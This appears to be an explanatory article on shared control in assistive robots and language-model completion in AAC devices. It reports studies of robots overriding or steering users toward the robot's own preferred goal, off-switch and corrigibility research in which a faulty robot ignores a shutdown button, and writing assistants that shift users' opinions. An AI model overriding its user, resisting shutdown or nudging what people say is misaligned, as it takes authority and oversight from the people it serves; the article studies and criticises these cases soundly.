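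A wrong explanation can fit a person's movements well by coincidence. In another test, people guided the arm to keep a cup of coffee away from their bodies. The model included distance from a laptop but not distance from people. Some of the routes also happened to avoid the laptop, and the program inferred from one of them, with high confidence, that the person wanted to protect the laptop. More demonstrations help only if some go near the laptop.

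Researchers also disagree about what a robot should do with input that doesn't fit any goal it knows. Zurek and his co-authors give the user full control. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working close to a person might ignore such corrections and carry on. Ignoring the input is right if it came from a spasm, but if the user has a new goal, ignoring it takes away their control when the robot least understands what they want.

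### Movement that the robot caused

Some programs infer the goal from the path of the robot's hand, but once the robot is helping, it produces part of that path itself. Suppose the cup and the bottle are each 50 centimetres from the hand, in directions 60 degrees apart, and the program rates the cup as slightly more likely. While the user sends nothing, the robot moves the hand 10 centimetres towards the cup. That movement is on the direct route to the cup, but reaching the bottle this way would take 55.8 centimetres in total instead of 50.

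If the program treats the path as the user's choice, it counts the 5.8-centimetre detour as evidence against the bottle, even though the user has not expressed any preference. It then assigns a higher probability to the cup and moves the hand further towards it, which it counts as more evidence.

Javdani and colleagues call this positive feedback. They avoid it by scoring only the user's commands, based on where the robot's hand was when the user gave each one. If the user sends nothing, the robot may move, but its estimate of what the user wants stays the same. When the robot is helping, programs that use the hand's motion as evidence, as *GUIDER* does, would have to separate the user's part of the motion from the robot's.

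The remedy is incomplete because the robot still affects the positions. In Javdani's experiments, the cost function gave extra probability to an object when the hand was close to it. A robot that had moved the hand to the wrong object could therefore become more confident in that guess just because the hand was near it.

### An automated search for failures

User studies can test only a few arrangements of objects. In *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020) searched for failures of hindsight optimisation in simulation, varying the objects' positions and the user's steering errors. Their program sorts scenarios into a grid by the distance between objects and the size of the errors. It keeps the scenario in each cell in which the robot took longest, and slightly changes the kept scenarios to make new ones.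 With two objects and 10,000 simulations, it filled 63% of the grid, compared with 48% for random sampling.

The robot failed when the objects were close together and the steering was erratic, as the researchers expected. But it also failed when one bottle stood directly behind another and the simulated user steered almost perfectly towards the farther one. The robot got stuck at the nearer bottle. Because the robot was close to that bottle, the program was confident that the user wanted it. The robot's pull towards the bottle then cancelled the user's push, which weakened near each point on the planned path.

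A push at full strength would have freed the robot, but someone with weak muscles may not be able to push that hard. Fontaine and Nikolaidis reproduced some of the failures on a real robot arm controlled with a joystick.

Removing the part of the cost function that favoured nearby objects fixed both of the failures they examined in detail. They also suggest allowing for users changing their minds, which limits how confident the program can become. Suppose each push towards an object multiplies its odds of being the goal by 3.4, and the user has already pushed towards the cup twenty times. The user would normally have to push towards the bottle 21 times to make it the more likely goal. If the program assumes a 1% chance at every step that the user has switched goals, four pushes are enough.

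### Users who adapt to the help

Even a program that scores only the user's commands usually assumes that people steer as they would without help. Aronson and Short (2024), in *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance*, tested this assumption with 24 people who popped moving bubbles in a computer game. In one round, the players steered alone. In another, the program supplied half the movement. In a third, it supplied all the movement and used their key presses only to infer which bubble they wanted.

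When the program supplied half of the movement, many players aimed roughly at a group of bubbles and left the precise steering to the program. When it supplied all of the movement, ten players said they pressed keys more or less at random, and eight said they pressed very little. The program still treated those presses as evidence of a goal. Scores were highest in this round, but any bubble earned points, so random presses would be much less useful to someone who wanted a particular object.

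Users also push against help they don't want. Suppose a user wants to go straight and the robot pulls 20 degrees to the left. If they share control equally, the user has to push 20 degrees to the right to stay on course. The program then treats that push as evidence that the user wants something on the right.

In a second experiment, 30 people tried to grasp a cup with a robot arm while the program pulled the arm towards places with no cup. They succeeded in 35% of their first four attempts, which required them to compensate for the pull. Some first moved the arm around to see how it responded. A program that infers goals would treat these movements as attempts to reach something.

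Designers could fit the user model to recordings made while the robot is assisting, and update it as the user gains experience. Showing users what the robot has inferred also helps, because they can then steer to correct a wrong guess.

### Priors built from other people

CASPER infers what a user wants with a vision-language model, whose common sense is largely knowledge of what people usually do. It suggests an action only when the model's repeated answers agree. Liu and colleagues found that wrong predictions were more common without this check, no matter how much of the user's steering the model had seen. In one example, CASPER made no suggestion while the gripper could have been heading for either a basket or a bag.

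Agreement among the model's answers shows that they are consistent, but they can all share the same bias. If a user carries a jar of pasta past the pot to put it away, every answer might be that the user wants to pour it in. As with the coffee robot, a user with an unusual wish gets the wrong guess, and here the guess comes with high confidence. CASPER does at least ask the user before it acts.

People also differ in how they steer. In *Conformalized Teleoperation*, Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to turn two joystick values into speeds for a robot arm's seven joints. The network also gave a range that was supposed to contain the intended speeds 90% of the time. For a simulated user who steered like the training data, the range contained them 68% of the time. For three real people and another simulated user, who steered differently, the range contained them less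 than 10% of the time. The range may be similarly unreliable for a person with a motor impairment if the robot has learned only from people without one.

### Sets of goals with a chosen error rate

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses a program's past errors to correct its confidence. It gives a set of possible goals rather than a single guess, and the set should include the right goal at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time.

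Suppose the designers have 99 past cases in which they know what the user wanted. For each case, they note the probability the program gave the true goal. The tenth-lowest of these probabilities becomes the threshold, and the set includes every goal that reaches it. If the threshold is 15% and the program now gives tea 60%, toast 30% and juice 10%, the set contains tea and toast, so the robot asks the user which one they want. If only one goal reaches the threshold, the robot can go ahead without asking.

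*Introspective Planning* (2024) gives examples in which KnowNo, an earlier robot planner that used conformal prediction, asked too much in one case and overstepped in another. The paper's planner generates explanations before it applies conformal prediction, which made the prediction sets more precise in these examples.

The 90% is an average over all cases. If nine requests in ten are routine, the set could include the right goal for 98% of the routine requests and only 18% of the unusual ones. The guarantee also requires new cases to resemble the past ones, so cases collected from other people may not be good enough. The set can't include a goal that was never on the list, although the list can include "none of these".

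Zhao and colleagues used a version that adapts to the individual. When the range misses the intended movement, the program adjusts a setting to widen later ranges. When the range contains the movement, the program adjusts the setting the other way by one-ninth as much, so in the long run the range misses about one time in ten. They trained the network on data in which half the grasps were by the handle, then tested this method on demonstrations by a person who always picked up a mug by its rim. The share of intended movements within the range rose from 52.7% to 92.6%. The network's errors were also larger where the range was wide, so a robot could stop or ask when the range is wide.

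But adapting takes time. With the settings they used, the method is guaranteed to come within 10 percentage points of its target error rate only after about 1,800 commands. That takes two minutes for a joystick read 15 times a second, and an hour and a half for a switch pressed every three seconds. The method can adapt faster than that, but with the people who steered differently, it had not reached 90% by the end of a short test.

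The program also needs data on which movement the user wanted. In that test, the researchers showed people a robot movement and asked which joystick input they would use for it. In daily use, that data would have to come from corrections, which may be as noisy as the user's other signals.

### Steering users towards another goal

A robot can also infer a person's goal correctly and try to change it. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017) wanted to correct mistaken choices, such as picking a bottle too heavy for the arm. Their program estimates a person's adaptability, the probability that they will switch to the robot's goal when they see the robot heading for it. The robot keeps heading for the goal it rates higher if the person seems adaptable, but switches to theirs if they insist on it.

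The researchers asked people to choose which of two bottles the robot arm should pick up first, then designated the other as better. The program scored 11 points for the better bottle and 10 for the chosen one, and lost up to 0.32 points for each step in which the robot visibly disagreed with the user. Over three steps of disagreement, it would lose at most 0.96 points, slightly less than the extra point for the better bottle.

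By the third and last attempt, 9 of 16 people were guiding the robot to the robot's preferred bottle. Only 2 of 17 people changed bottles when the robot simply followed their wishes. Trust did not differ significantly between these two groups, although a moderate difference could go undetected in groups this small. People trusted the robot significantly less when it always went to its preferred bottle.

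This arrangement weakens users' authority even when the robot ends up following their choice. The program controlled the arm, using the joystick input as evidence of what the person wanted and how firmly they would insist. Users could keep their choice only by repeating it while the arm moved the other way.

Repeating a choice is easy with a joystick but hard for someone who tires quickly or needs several seconds for each press. The program could mistake their silence, or a misread signal, for willingness to switch. If it later learned the user's habits from these sessions, it would record the robot's choice as the user's. The robot could instead say that the bottle may be too heavy and ask whether to take the other one. The user would then know why the robot suggested switching and could decide with one answer.

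## Does a noisy signal justify overriding the user?

Even a well-calibrated program has to choose when its best guess about what the user wants conflicts with the command it has just received. Decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, seems to favour the guess whenever the command is unreliable enough. Following that rule would give the people with the weakest signals the least authority over their own machines.

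Suppose a user can choose between A and B, and their habits give A a prior probability of 80%. This time they want B. The machine reads their switch correctly 70% of the time and registers a press for B. Bayes' rule raises the probability of B from 20% to 37%. A is still more likely, so a machine that acts at once does A and overrides the user, as the coffee robot did.

If the machine waits for one more press and reads B again, the probability of B rises to 58% and the decision reverses, even though the user's wish and the prior have not changed.

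Always doing A succeeds 80% of the time. Asking for a second press whenever the first reading is B, and doing B only if the second reading agrees, raises that to 83% and requires the extra press in 38% of cases. This small average gain understates the benefit to people who want B, who go from never getting it to getting it 49% of the time.

### The off-switch game

The formal argument about obedience comes from AI safety research on how to build machines that people can correct or turn off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot considering an action. The robot can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to allow it or switch the robot off.

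The action has a value U to the person, which may be negative, and switching off has a value of zero. The person knows U. The robot is uncertain about it, but its only aim is to do what is best for the person. Its incentive to wait is

Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0)

where π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action of value U. The first term is the average value of waiting, and the second is the value of the better alternative, acting or switching off.

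If the person always answers correctly, Δ is never negative, because the person blocks only harmful actions. If the person makes mistakes, the robot has to weigh them against its own. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, derive a simpler form:

value of waiting = P(good) · P(right answer if good) · gain − P(bad) · P(wrong answer if bad) · loss

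Suppose an action will either gain the person 10 points or lose them 10, and the robot is 80% sure of the gain. Acting at once is worth 8 − 2 = 6 points on average. Waiting for the person's answer and following it is worth 10p − 2 points, where p is the probability that the answer is right. This is more than 6 only if p is above 80%. So when the possible gain and loss are equal, the robot should wait only for someone who is right more often than its own guess. In this example, it should wait for an answer from a switch that is right 95% of the time, but not from one that is right 70% of the time.

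Higher stakes can change the result. If the bad outcome would lose 40 points, acting gains nothing on average, while waiting for the 70%-accurate answer gains an average of 3.2 points.

Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake:

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

A larger β here means more mistakes, the opposite of its meaning in goal inference. With β at 1, the person allows an action worth 3 points 95% of the time and one worth half a point 62% of the time. If the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², then

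Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(correction)

The slope π′ measures how strongly the person's answer depends on the action's value, and a correction is an answer that contradicts the robot's best guess. A robot therefore defers more when it is uncertain, and less when the person's answers depend only weakly on what is good for them.

They give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Offering the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, because a toddler can't judge the driving. They add that the same argument "clearly would not apply to an adult with a physical disability".

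The formula does not enforce that exception, because π(U) reflects only how often the answer is right. An adult whose switch is misread 30% of the time gets the same result as someone who misjudges 30% of the questions. The two cases are equivalent because Wängberg and his co-authors represent every kind of irrationality as a single probability of choosing wrongly.

### When inference beats obedience

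Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, study a series of orders. At each step the person orders an action, and the robot either carries it out or does something else. Only the person knows how much they care about features such as speed or comfort, and they sometimes give orders that don't serve their own preferences. The robot estimates the preferences from the orders and takes the action that scores best. Its "autonomy advantage" is

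Δ = E[R(robot's action) − R(ordered action)]

where R is the value to the person. Milli and her co-authors proved that a robot that makes the best use of the evidence never does worse on average than one that obeys every order. It obeys every order itself only if the person never makes mistakes. It has this advantage because it can pool many orders. If someone chooses the smooth route nine times and the rough one once, the tenth order may be a slip.

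In the long run, people who make more mistakes gain more from a robot that sometimes disobeys them, although the robot takes longer to learn what they want.

But the proof assumes that the robot's model of the person is correct. Suppose three routes score −1, 0 and +1 on both speed and smoothness, and the user orders the middle one because it passes a friend's house. No weighting of speed and smoothness puts that route ahead of both the others, so a robot that considers only those two features will never choose it, however often the user orders it. A goal missing from the list causes the same kind of failure. In simulations, robots whose models lacked features obeyed too little and could do worse than blindly obedient robots. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than blindly obedient ones.

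Milli and her co-authors therefore advise designers to err on the side of obedience for now. They also propose a check in which the robot obeys a trial set of orders, ten in their test, and calculates whether it would have followed each one if it had been the first. With a sound model and the right estimation method, the robot should follow nearly every first order. If it would have disobeyed more often than that, its model is probably missing something and it should keep obeying.

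In this model, though, an order is whatever the machine recorded. If a two-way switch is read correctly 70% of the time, a robot that obeys every reading does the opposite of what the user asked 30% of the time. For people with noisy signals, erring on the side of obedience has to mean carrying out the command they meant to send. This requires inferring the command, but not judging whether it was wise.

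### A stop that doesn't depend on the model

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) tested what happens when the robot's account of human preferences contains a programming error. In his example, a robot has a 10% chance of a sign error, which does serious harm in half of those cases. The person loses 50 points when harm occurs, an expected loss of 2.5, and can never gain more than 2. Adding an off button didn't help, because the faulty robot had no incentive to obey it. When Carey hard-coded the robot to stop on command, the person could expect to gain 0.9 points. He concludes that the theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button". Even this safeguard failed if the robot could avoid situations in which the button worked.

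*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes ranking a machine's aims so that deference comes first, whether or not the machine is uncertain about what people want.

The stop command also needs a single meaning. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, show that the off-switch result depends on a single round, a rational person and answers that take no time or effort. Over many rounds, a robot might ignore an instruction to switch off because its next proposal could be welcome. Adding a third answer, "wait", solves this by letting the person reject one proposal without ending the session. Someone with a single switch would need a way to send "wait", such as a longer press, which takes time and can be misread.

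### Listening again or overruling

Repeating a signal reduces the effect of channel noise but does little to correct the user's own errors of choice. In the off-switch example, the robot should defer only to answers that are right more than 80% of the time. One press of a switch that registers the correct answer 70% of the time falls short, but the majority of five presses is right 84% of the time, so the robot should defer to it. If the switch is perfect but the person misjudges 30% of such questions, five presses would probably all give the same answer, which would still be right only 70% of the time.

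Channel noise is therefore a reason to ask the user to repeat the signal. Only a choice error could be a reason to override the user, because repeating the signal doesn't remove the error. If the misreadings aren't independent, as with a badly calibrated gaze tracker, the machine needs a different kind of signal as well as more repetitions.

User error and machine error also respond differently to stakes. People may take more care over important decisions, as the off-switch formula assumes, but a machine misreads a press about a staircase as often as one about a television channel. High stakes are a reason to ask someone with a noisy switch for more presses, which leaves the decision with them.

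A program that evaluates people only by their recorded commands will confuse bad decisions with errors in the input channel. Someone who always decides well but uses a switch that records the intended command 70% of the time appears to choose wrongly 30% of the time. Designers can measure the channel's errors separately, as Gopinath and his colleagues did by asking people to produce a specific sip or puff.

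Listening also requires that some signal from the user can change the outcome. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a case where no signal can. A person and a robot each add one block to a stack of two. One possible shape needs both new blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. The person wants the first shape, but the robot assigns only a 20% probability to that.

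If the person puts a block at the side, the robot treats this as the only good move for the first shape and one of two good moves for the second. That raises the probability of the first shape to only 33%, so the robot puts its block on top. If the person starts on top, the robot adds its block at the side. Either opening move leads to the second shape, although the person has made no mistake.

The robot can solve this by treating the move as a deliberate message. Someone who wanted the second shape could just as easily have started on top, so the robot can take starting at the side to mean the first shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that a perfectly rational user can then get either shape, whatever the robot's prior. If the channel is right only 70% of the time, however, the message would raise the probability of the first shape to just 37%, and the user would again need a second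 signal.

### When there is no time for a second press

Suppose a wheelchair that can brake at 1 metre per second squared is moving at 1 metre per second towards a kerb 2 metres away. It has to start braking within 1.5 seconds to stop before the kerb, but its user needs 3 seconds for each press. The program can't wait for an answer, but it can choose the action that is easiest to reverse. If it brakes and the user wanted to go on, they lose a few seconds and can then tell it to continue.

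The machine may also have information that the user lacks. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) proves that a machine should then sometimes act without asking, even when the person is perfectly rational. In the paper's example, an assistant has code for deleting files that works on either the old or the new version of an operating system. The assistant can tell which version the code is for, but only the user knows which version they have. Old code fails harmlessly on the new system, while new code crashes the old one. The best policy is to run old code at once and ask about new code. This scores 1.75 points on average, compared with 1 for always asking.

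That result depends on the person and the machine being unable to share their information. If the machine can pass on everything it has observed, the person can make the decision alone. A wheelchair that detects a step behind its user could brake, warn them about the step, and let them decide whether to reverse.

Sometimes stopping is dangerous, for example halfway across a road. The machine then has to act on its current estimate of what the user wants, and channel noise can justify an override because no second press is possible. Designers can make such cases rarer by limiting speed. If the sensors reach 4 metres and the user needs 6 seconds for two presses, the chair has to stay below about 0.63 metres per second, roughly half walking pace. Some users might prefer to go faster and accept more automatic braking, and they should be able to choose.

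### The right to take risks

People may also object to protection even when the machine has read them correctly. The classic statement is Perske's *The Dignity of Risk and the Mentally Retarded* (1972), whose title uses the term then current for people with intellectual disabilities. Perske directed an association for them in Omaha and had visited Denmark and Sweden to study their services.

In Stockholm, Perske found youth clubs whose organisers took members to unfamiliar parts of the city and expected them to get home alone. In factories, he saw people with intellectual disabilities operating heavy punch presses. One foreman taught deaf workers to watch for signs that a machine was about to break, because they couldn't hear it. Perske concluded that "there can be a dehumanizing indignity in safety". He gives no accident figures, so his account doesn't show how dangerous these practices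 were. He argues that removing ordinary risks also does harm, by holding back people's development and making others think less of them.

Disabled advocates also argue that disabled people should judge for themselves what they need and which risks to take. ILRU's *Freedom of Movement* (2000), a history of the independent living movement by an author with a disability, calls disabled people "the most knowledgeable experts about our own needs and issues". It adds that needs change, so someone may require a different wheelchair next year. A prior built from old records or from other people can miss what the user knows about their own needs and how those needs have changed. In *Dignity of Risk*, Meadours, who is a self-advocate, and Gaventa describe the right to be in risky situations as a foundation of self-determination, partly because people learn from their mistakes. The UN disability convention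 lists the freedom to make one's own choices among its principles.

Carers can overestimate danger, and so can the people who write a robot's cost function. The *HCBS Download Newsletter May 2026*, from Virginia's disability services agency (DBHDS), warns providers that they tend to imagine the worst, although most risks do not lead to harm. If the designers of a robotic wheelchair count a collision as 100 times as bad as an unnecessary stop, the chair will stop whenever the chance of a collision is above about 1%, even though its user might accept a 5% chance of scraping a door frame.

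The right to take risks covers risks the person chose. A machine that misreads "stay" as "go" exposes the user to a risk they didn't choose, so checking a dangerous command with the user respects this right. Because checking takes many more presses with a noisy switch, users could instead give permission in advance for, say, a steep ramp they use every day.

### The case for protective override

Some harms leave a person unable to make any further choices. An accident may also hurt people more badly if they can't break a fall or call for help. These are reasons to protect users automatically from severe and irreversible harm, particularly when a brief stop is enough to prevent it.

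The case for overriding the user is stronger when they don't understand the danger. Suppose a person with dementia drives a wheelchair towards a busy road, believing that it leads to the garden. The chair has decoded the command correctly, and asking for a second press would only produce the same command. But the person wants to reach the garden, so stopping the chair and offering to take them there serves their goal better than obeying.

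A diagnosis alone doesn't show that someone is making this kind of mistake. Perske describes a ten-year-old boy who wandered away from an institution in freezing weather. Two teenage residents with intellectual disabilities asked to join the search. Staff took some time to agree, and the two then found him. The staff realised afterwards that they had overlooked what 75 other young residents could do.

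Perske wanted people to have a "fair and prudent share" of risk, matched to their abilities, and he saw homes where supervision ranged from intensive to none. A machine could likewise protect the user against particular dangers, with carers and the user relaxing that protection as the user shows they can manage. The case for protection should rest on evidence about that person and that kind of decision, not on a history of misread commands.

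The hardest case is a user with both a noisy switch and a cognitive impairment. Repeated presses can establish what the user wants, but not whether they understand the danger. If there is time, the machine can hold still while someone who knows the user explains the risk and helps them decide. Holding still is easier to justify than taking a different action on their behalf, because it leaves the original choice open.

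## Whose words are they when a language model completes the message?

A speech device can stay silent until its user has typed every word, but at two words a minute, the conversation has usually moved on by then. A language model can complete the message sooner, but the user wants to express themselves, and a wrong guess attributes to them something they didn't mean. This mistake is harder for others to notice than a robot bringing the wrong cup, because listeners have no reason to doubt a fluent sentence.

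### From the next word to the whole reply

Most AAC keyboards suggest endings for the current word and guesses at the next one. Older programs base these suggestions on how often short sequences of words occur, and typically look back no more than four words. Large language models can use everything the user has typed and the conversation so far, so they can also predict whole sentences. *It's Complicated* (Frisch, Wade and colleagues, 2026) calls this the long-standing "holy grail" of AAC.

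With abbreviation expansion, the user outlines the sentence first. *Using large language models to accelerate communication for eye gaze typing users* (Cai, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2024) describes one such system, SpeakFaster. The user types the first letter of each word, such as "ishpitb", and the model lists the five most likely phrases. If "I saw him play in the bedroom" is among them, the user selects it and the device speaks it. This takes eight selections, compared with about thirty to type the sentence in full.

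If the right phrase is missing, the user can spell out one or more words, in full or in part. If a phrase has just one wrong word, such as "backyard" for "bedroom", the user can select that word and see others with the same first letter. The user can still write any sentence, though in the worst case this means spelling every word.

The initials can't decide between phrases that share them. In simplified form,

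P(phrase | initials, conversation) ∝ P(phrase | conversation) if the initials match, and 0 if they don't

Suppose the user types "inmt" for "I need my tablets", and the model gives "I need more tea" nine times the probability. The initials fit both phrases, so the odds stay at 9 to 1 for tea. The user has to spot the right phrase in the list or add a letter to rule out tea, for example by typing "ta" for the last word.

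Other systems write the whole reply. The device transcribes what the other person says, and a language model drafts possible answers. In *Why So Serious?*, Weinberg, Kadoma and colleagues (2025) built four versions for people who want to make a joke before the moment passes. In the first, the user selects remarks to respond to and can then select keywords from them. The second offers only keywords, and the third also asks for associations with each keyword. The fourth writes a joke without any input, and the user can accept it, edit it or ask for another.

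These methods differ in how much of the message the user supplies. If every character in "I saw him play in the bedroom" had a probability of one half, spelling the sentence would take 29 bits, one for each character. Someone who picks one of four ready-made replies supplies at most two bits, and the model fills in the rest from the conversation and what people usually say. The reply may be exactly what the user wanted, but picking it gives much less evidence of that than spelling it out would.

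### How much time completion saves

In simulations, an ideal user of SpeakFaster needed 34 selections per 100 characters, compared with 52 for ordinary word prediction. Initials alone were enough for about two thirds of the replies when the model had the earlier conversation, and for about half as many when it didn't. The savings therefore depend partly on recording what other people say. Frisch and colleagues note that researchers still need to find out whether users and the people around them would want this recording.

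Two people with ALS who typed by gaze wrote 29% to 60% faster with SpeakFaster than with their usual kind of prediction. With the same gain, someone who types 8 words per minute would reach 10 to 13, still only about a tenth of the speed of speech.

Nineteen people who don't use AAC also tried SpeakFaster, on a phone. They saved about as many selections as the simulations predicted, but their speed hardly changed, probably because reading suggestions takes time. Suppose a suggestion saves 20 selections and takes 5 seconds to read. Someone who needs a quarter of a second per selection gains no time, while someone who needs a full second gains 15 seconds.

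*Text Typing Using Blink-to-Alphabet Tree for Patients with Neuro-Locomotor Disabilities* reports a larger gain. Ten participants typed 1.4 to 2.3 times as fast with its blink-controlled system as with three other methods. A language model completes and corrects the text, but the system also has a new way of choosing letters, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects. The test covered only four messages, such as "hot" and "change body position".

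### What users did with the suggestions

In *The less I type, the better* (Valencia, Cave and colleagues, 2023), 12 AAC users tried live suggestions from a language model to extend a short reply, answer a question about themselves and ask for help. They expected the suggestions to save time and effort. They also wanted the phrases to reflect their own style and preferences.

A model can often predict how a user would ask for a window to be opened, but it can't determine where they grew up unless they have provided that information. An invented answer to a question about their life could sound just as natural as a true one.

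In the joke-writing study, five AAC users held role-played conversations with a researcher under time pressure, and four of them tried the fully automatic version. Two of the four liked it best because it was simple, though its designers had expected people to dislike losing control. Weinberg and colleagues conclude that AAC users will trade agency for speed when timing matters.

The recordings cast some doubt on that conclusion. One participant asked the automatic version for a new joke at least 24 times but used only three of its suggestions, editing each one, and otherwise typed their own. Another typed every comment himself, perhaps because his gaze keyboard covered the suggestions. One of the two who liked the automatic version also found it hard to wait for the program when he had already thought of a reply.

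The other was a woman with a profound motor disability, who relied on a researcher to click for her. When the researcher asked her opinion of pineapple on pizza, she let the program generate the reply, which described the combination as a "funky dance party in your mouth". The researcher learned that she was willing to make the joke, but not whether she liked pineapple on pizza. She said afterwards that the AI "matched my intentions and also influenced it".

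Participants thought the first version, in which they chose the remarks to respond to, matched their intentions best, but they rated it the least helpful for producing jokes. Two of them had trouble scrolling through the conversation with a joystick or their gaze, so the version that gave them more control over the joke also required movements they found difficult.

### A model trained on one man's messages

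When generic suggestions don't sound like the user, one remedy is to train the model on the user's own messages. Tobias Weinberg, the lead researcher on the joke study, lost his speech at 15 and has used AAC since. He usually types on his phone and shows people the screen. *I, Robot?* (Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 2026) describes how he collected seven months of his face-to-face messages, 19,764 in all, and used them to adapt a commercial language model. He then used the model's suggestions for three months.

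The model learned a more polite version of Weinberg, partly because collecting his messages changed what he wrote. Within two weeks he was avoiding swear words, gossip and dark jokes because he knew the app was storing his words. He once went back to his old notes app to complain about a neighbour. Before training the model, the researchers also ran a filter that removed 269 messages with offensive language. Weinberg agreed with this because he didn't trust the model to judge when swearing was appropriate.

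During the three months he wrote 6,564 messages and accepted suggestions in 153, about 2%. In those 153, he accepted an average of 7.5 words per message. If his messages were as long as before, the model wrote about one word in fifty overall. He averaged 41.7 words per minute with suggestions and 31.4 without, but the speeds varied enormously, and he may have accepted suggestions mostly in messages that were easy to complete.

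The model was most useful when he was explaining his research. It also switched between Spanish and English as he does, and produced Argentine slang he would have chosen himself. In a hurry at an airport, he rejected all 130 suggestions. When he helped a friend fix code, the suggestions were irrelevant in 66 of 68 messages.

On average, he rated his control over how the app represented his voice 3.94 out of 5. But he noticed the model steering conversations towards familiar topics and vocabulary. Once, when he was describing another study, the model added that the researcher "later analyzed the themes in the responses". He hadn't planned to say this, but he kept it because it was accurate.

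Training the model on his own words didn't prevent unwelcome disclosures. Its suggestions mentioned his religious background when he was introducing himself to an academic and when he was chatting with a colleague about the weekend. The model had no access to the rest of the conversation or information about who was present. A suggestion can therefore be true and sound like the user, yet still be something they wouldn't say to the person they're talking to.

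Weinberg types on a full keyboard and can ignore a bad suggestion with almost no effort. Someone who uses a switch has more to gain from completion but would also find it harder to replace an unwanted sentence.

### Bradford Smith's replies

Bradford Smith, who has ALS and cannot speak, was the third person to receive a brain implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink, and he uses it to move a computer cursor. In 2025 he invited questions on the social network X and used Grok, a chatbot from another of Musk's companies, to draft answers. Smith explained that he had drafted them with AI but took responsibility for what they said, as Tangermann reports in *Nonverbal Neuralink Patient Is Using Brain Implant and Grok to Generate Replies*. He posted one reply saying that he was typing "straight from my brain", although Grok had helped to write it.

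For live conversation, Smith uses an app that listens to the other person, offers possible replies and speaks his choice in a copy of his old voice. According to CIOTechOutlook, he says it isn't perfect but "keeps me in the conversation". When a friend wanted a present for a girlfriend who loves horses, the app suggested a bouquet of carrots. Smith chose that reply and later praised the idea as creative and funny.

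Smith says he is the author because he chooses the words and takes responsibility for them. He hadn't thought of the suggestion his friend received, but he approved of it. Someone who wanted to know what Smith would have suggested on his own would have been misled.

His choice also depends on what the program offers. Tangermann asks whether Musk, who controls the implant, the chatbot and the social network, could influence the answers. There is no evidence that he did. But if a chatbot never drafted a criticism of its owner, a user who only picked from its drafts would never make one. Smith could still type the criticism himself, though more slowly.

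Eran Klein, a neurologist who commented on Smith's case, had already studied how people facing the loss of speech regard such systems. For *Ethical issues raised by incorporating personalized language models*, Klein, Kinsella and colleagues conducted 15 interviews and collected 51 online surveys from people with neurodegenerative diseases. Participants responded to six imagined cases in which a brain-computer interface used a person's own words and phrases. Their experience of the disease shaped what they wanted from a personalized language model. They judged it partly by whether it would help or harm their relationships, and they also cared about privacy. Because the systems were imagined, these views may change once someone depends on one every day.

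The sound of a message matters as well as its wording. For *Me, Myself, and My Voice* (2026), Weinberg, Hong and colleagues surveyed 53 AAC users in eight countries and interviewed six. Most found their synthetic voice adequate for practical purposes, but non-binary, transgender and non-US-born respondents felt less well represented by theirs. Weinberg himself had spent months refining an artificial voice with an Argentine accent. After the company updated its software, the voice sometimes changed accent mid-sentence. Users of cloned or custom voices need a way to keep the version they chose.

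### Suggestions that change the message

Word prediction is meant to help people say what they already have in mind, but its suggestions can also change what they want to say. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked people to write about whether social media is good for society. Those given an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side argued for that side more often, and their opinions in a later survey had moved the same way.

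Newer experiments have found that AI help affects both the style and the meaning of what people write. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025) compared Indian and American writers and found that suggestions made the Indians write more like the Americans. *Me, Myself, and My Voice* cites work by Abdulhai and colleagues in which AI help systematically shifted the intended meaning of people's texts towards more conventional positions.

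These experiments tested general writing assistance, and AAC users could be affected more or less than other writers. They have a stronger reason to accept a suggestion, because typing an alternative takes them longer, but many have also spent years defending their own way of speaking. Weinberg's diary and the comment from the joke study show that AAC users notice such influence, but neither measures how large it is.

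Ordinary typing tests can't measure it either, because in most of them participants copy set phrases and have no message of their own for the model to change. Frisch and colleagues recommend also letting people compose freely. They also suggest having participants review their own logs over time and rate how accurate each assisted message was and how much control they kept. To detect influence, researchers could ask people a yes-or-no question, let them write about it with an assistant that favours a randomly chosen side, and ask again a week later.

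### Words the user never meant to send

Some systems pick up words that the user wasn't trying to communicate. The speech implant that one man with ALS uses at home decodes his deliberate attempts to speak. In *Inner Speech in Motor Cortex and Implications for Speech Neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025) tested whether implants could also decode inner speech, the words people say silently to themselves, which would spare users the effort of attempting to speak.

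Four people with paralysis imagined saying sentences while electrodes recorded activity in the motor cortex. The patterns resembled those of attempted speech but were weaker. With a vocabulary of 125,000 words, the decoder reached up to 74% accuracy. If errors on each word were independent, a ten-word sentence would come out entirely right about 5% of the time. The decoder also picked up some words that nobody had asked the participants to imagine, such as numbers when they silently counted shapes on a screen.

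The researchers tested two safeguards. For people who communicate by attempting to speak, they trained the decoder to treat inner speech as silence. For people who want to use inner speech, they added a mental password. The decoder produced no text until the user imagined the phrase "chitty chitty bang bang", which it recognised more than 98% of the time.

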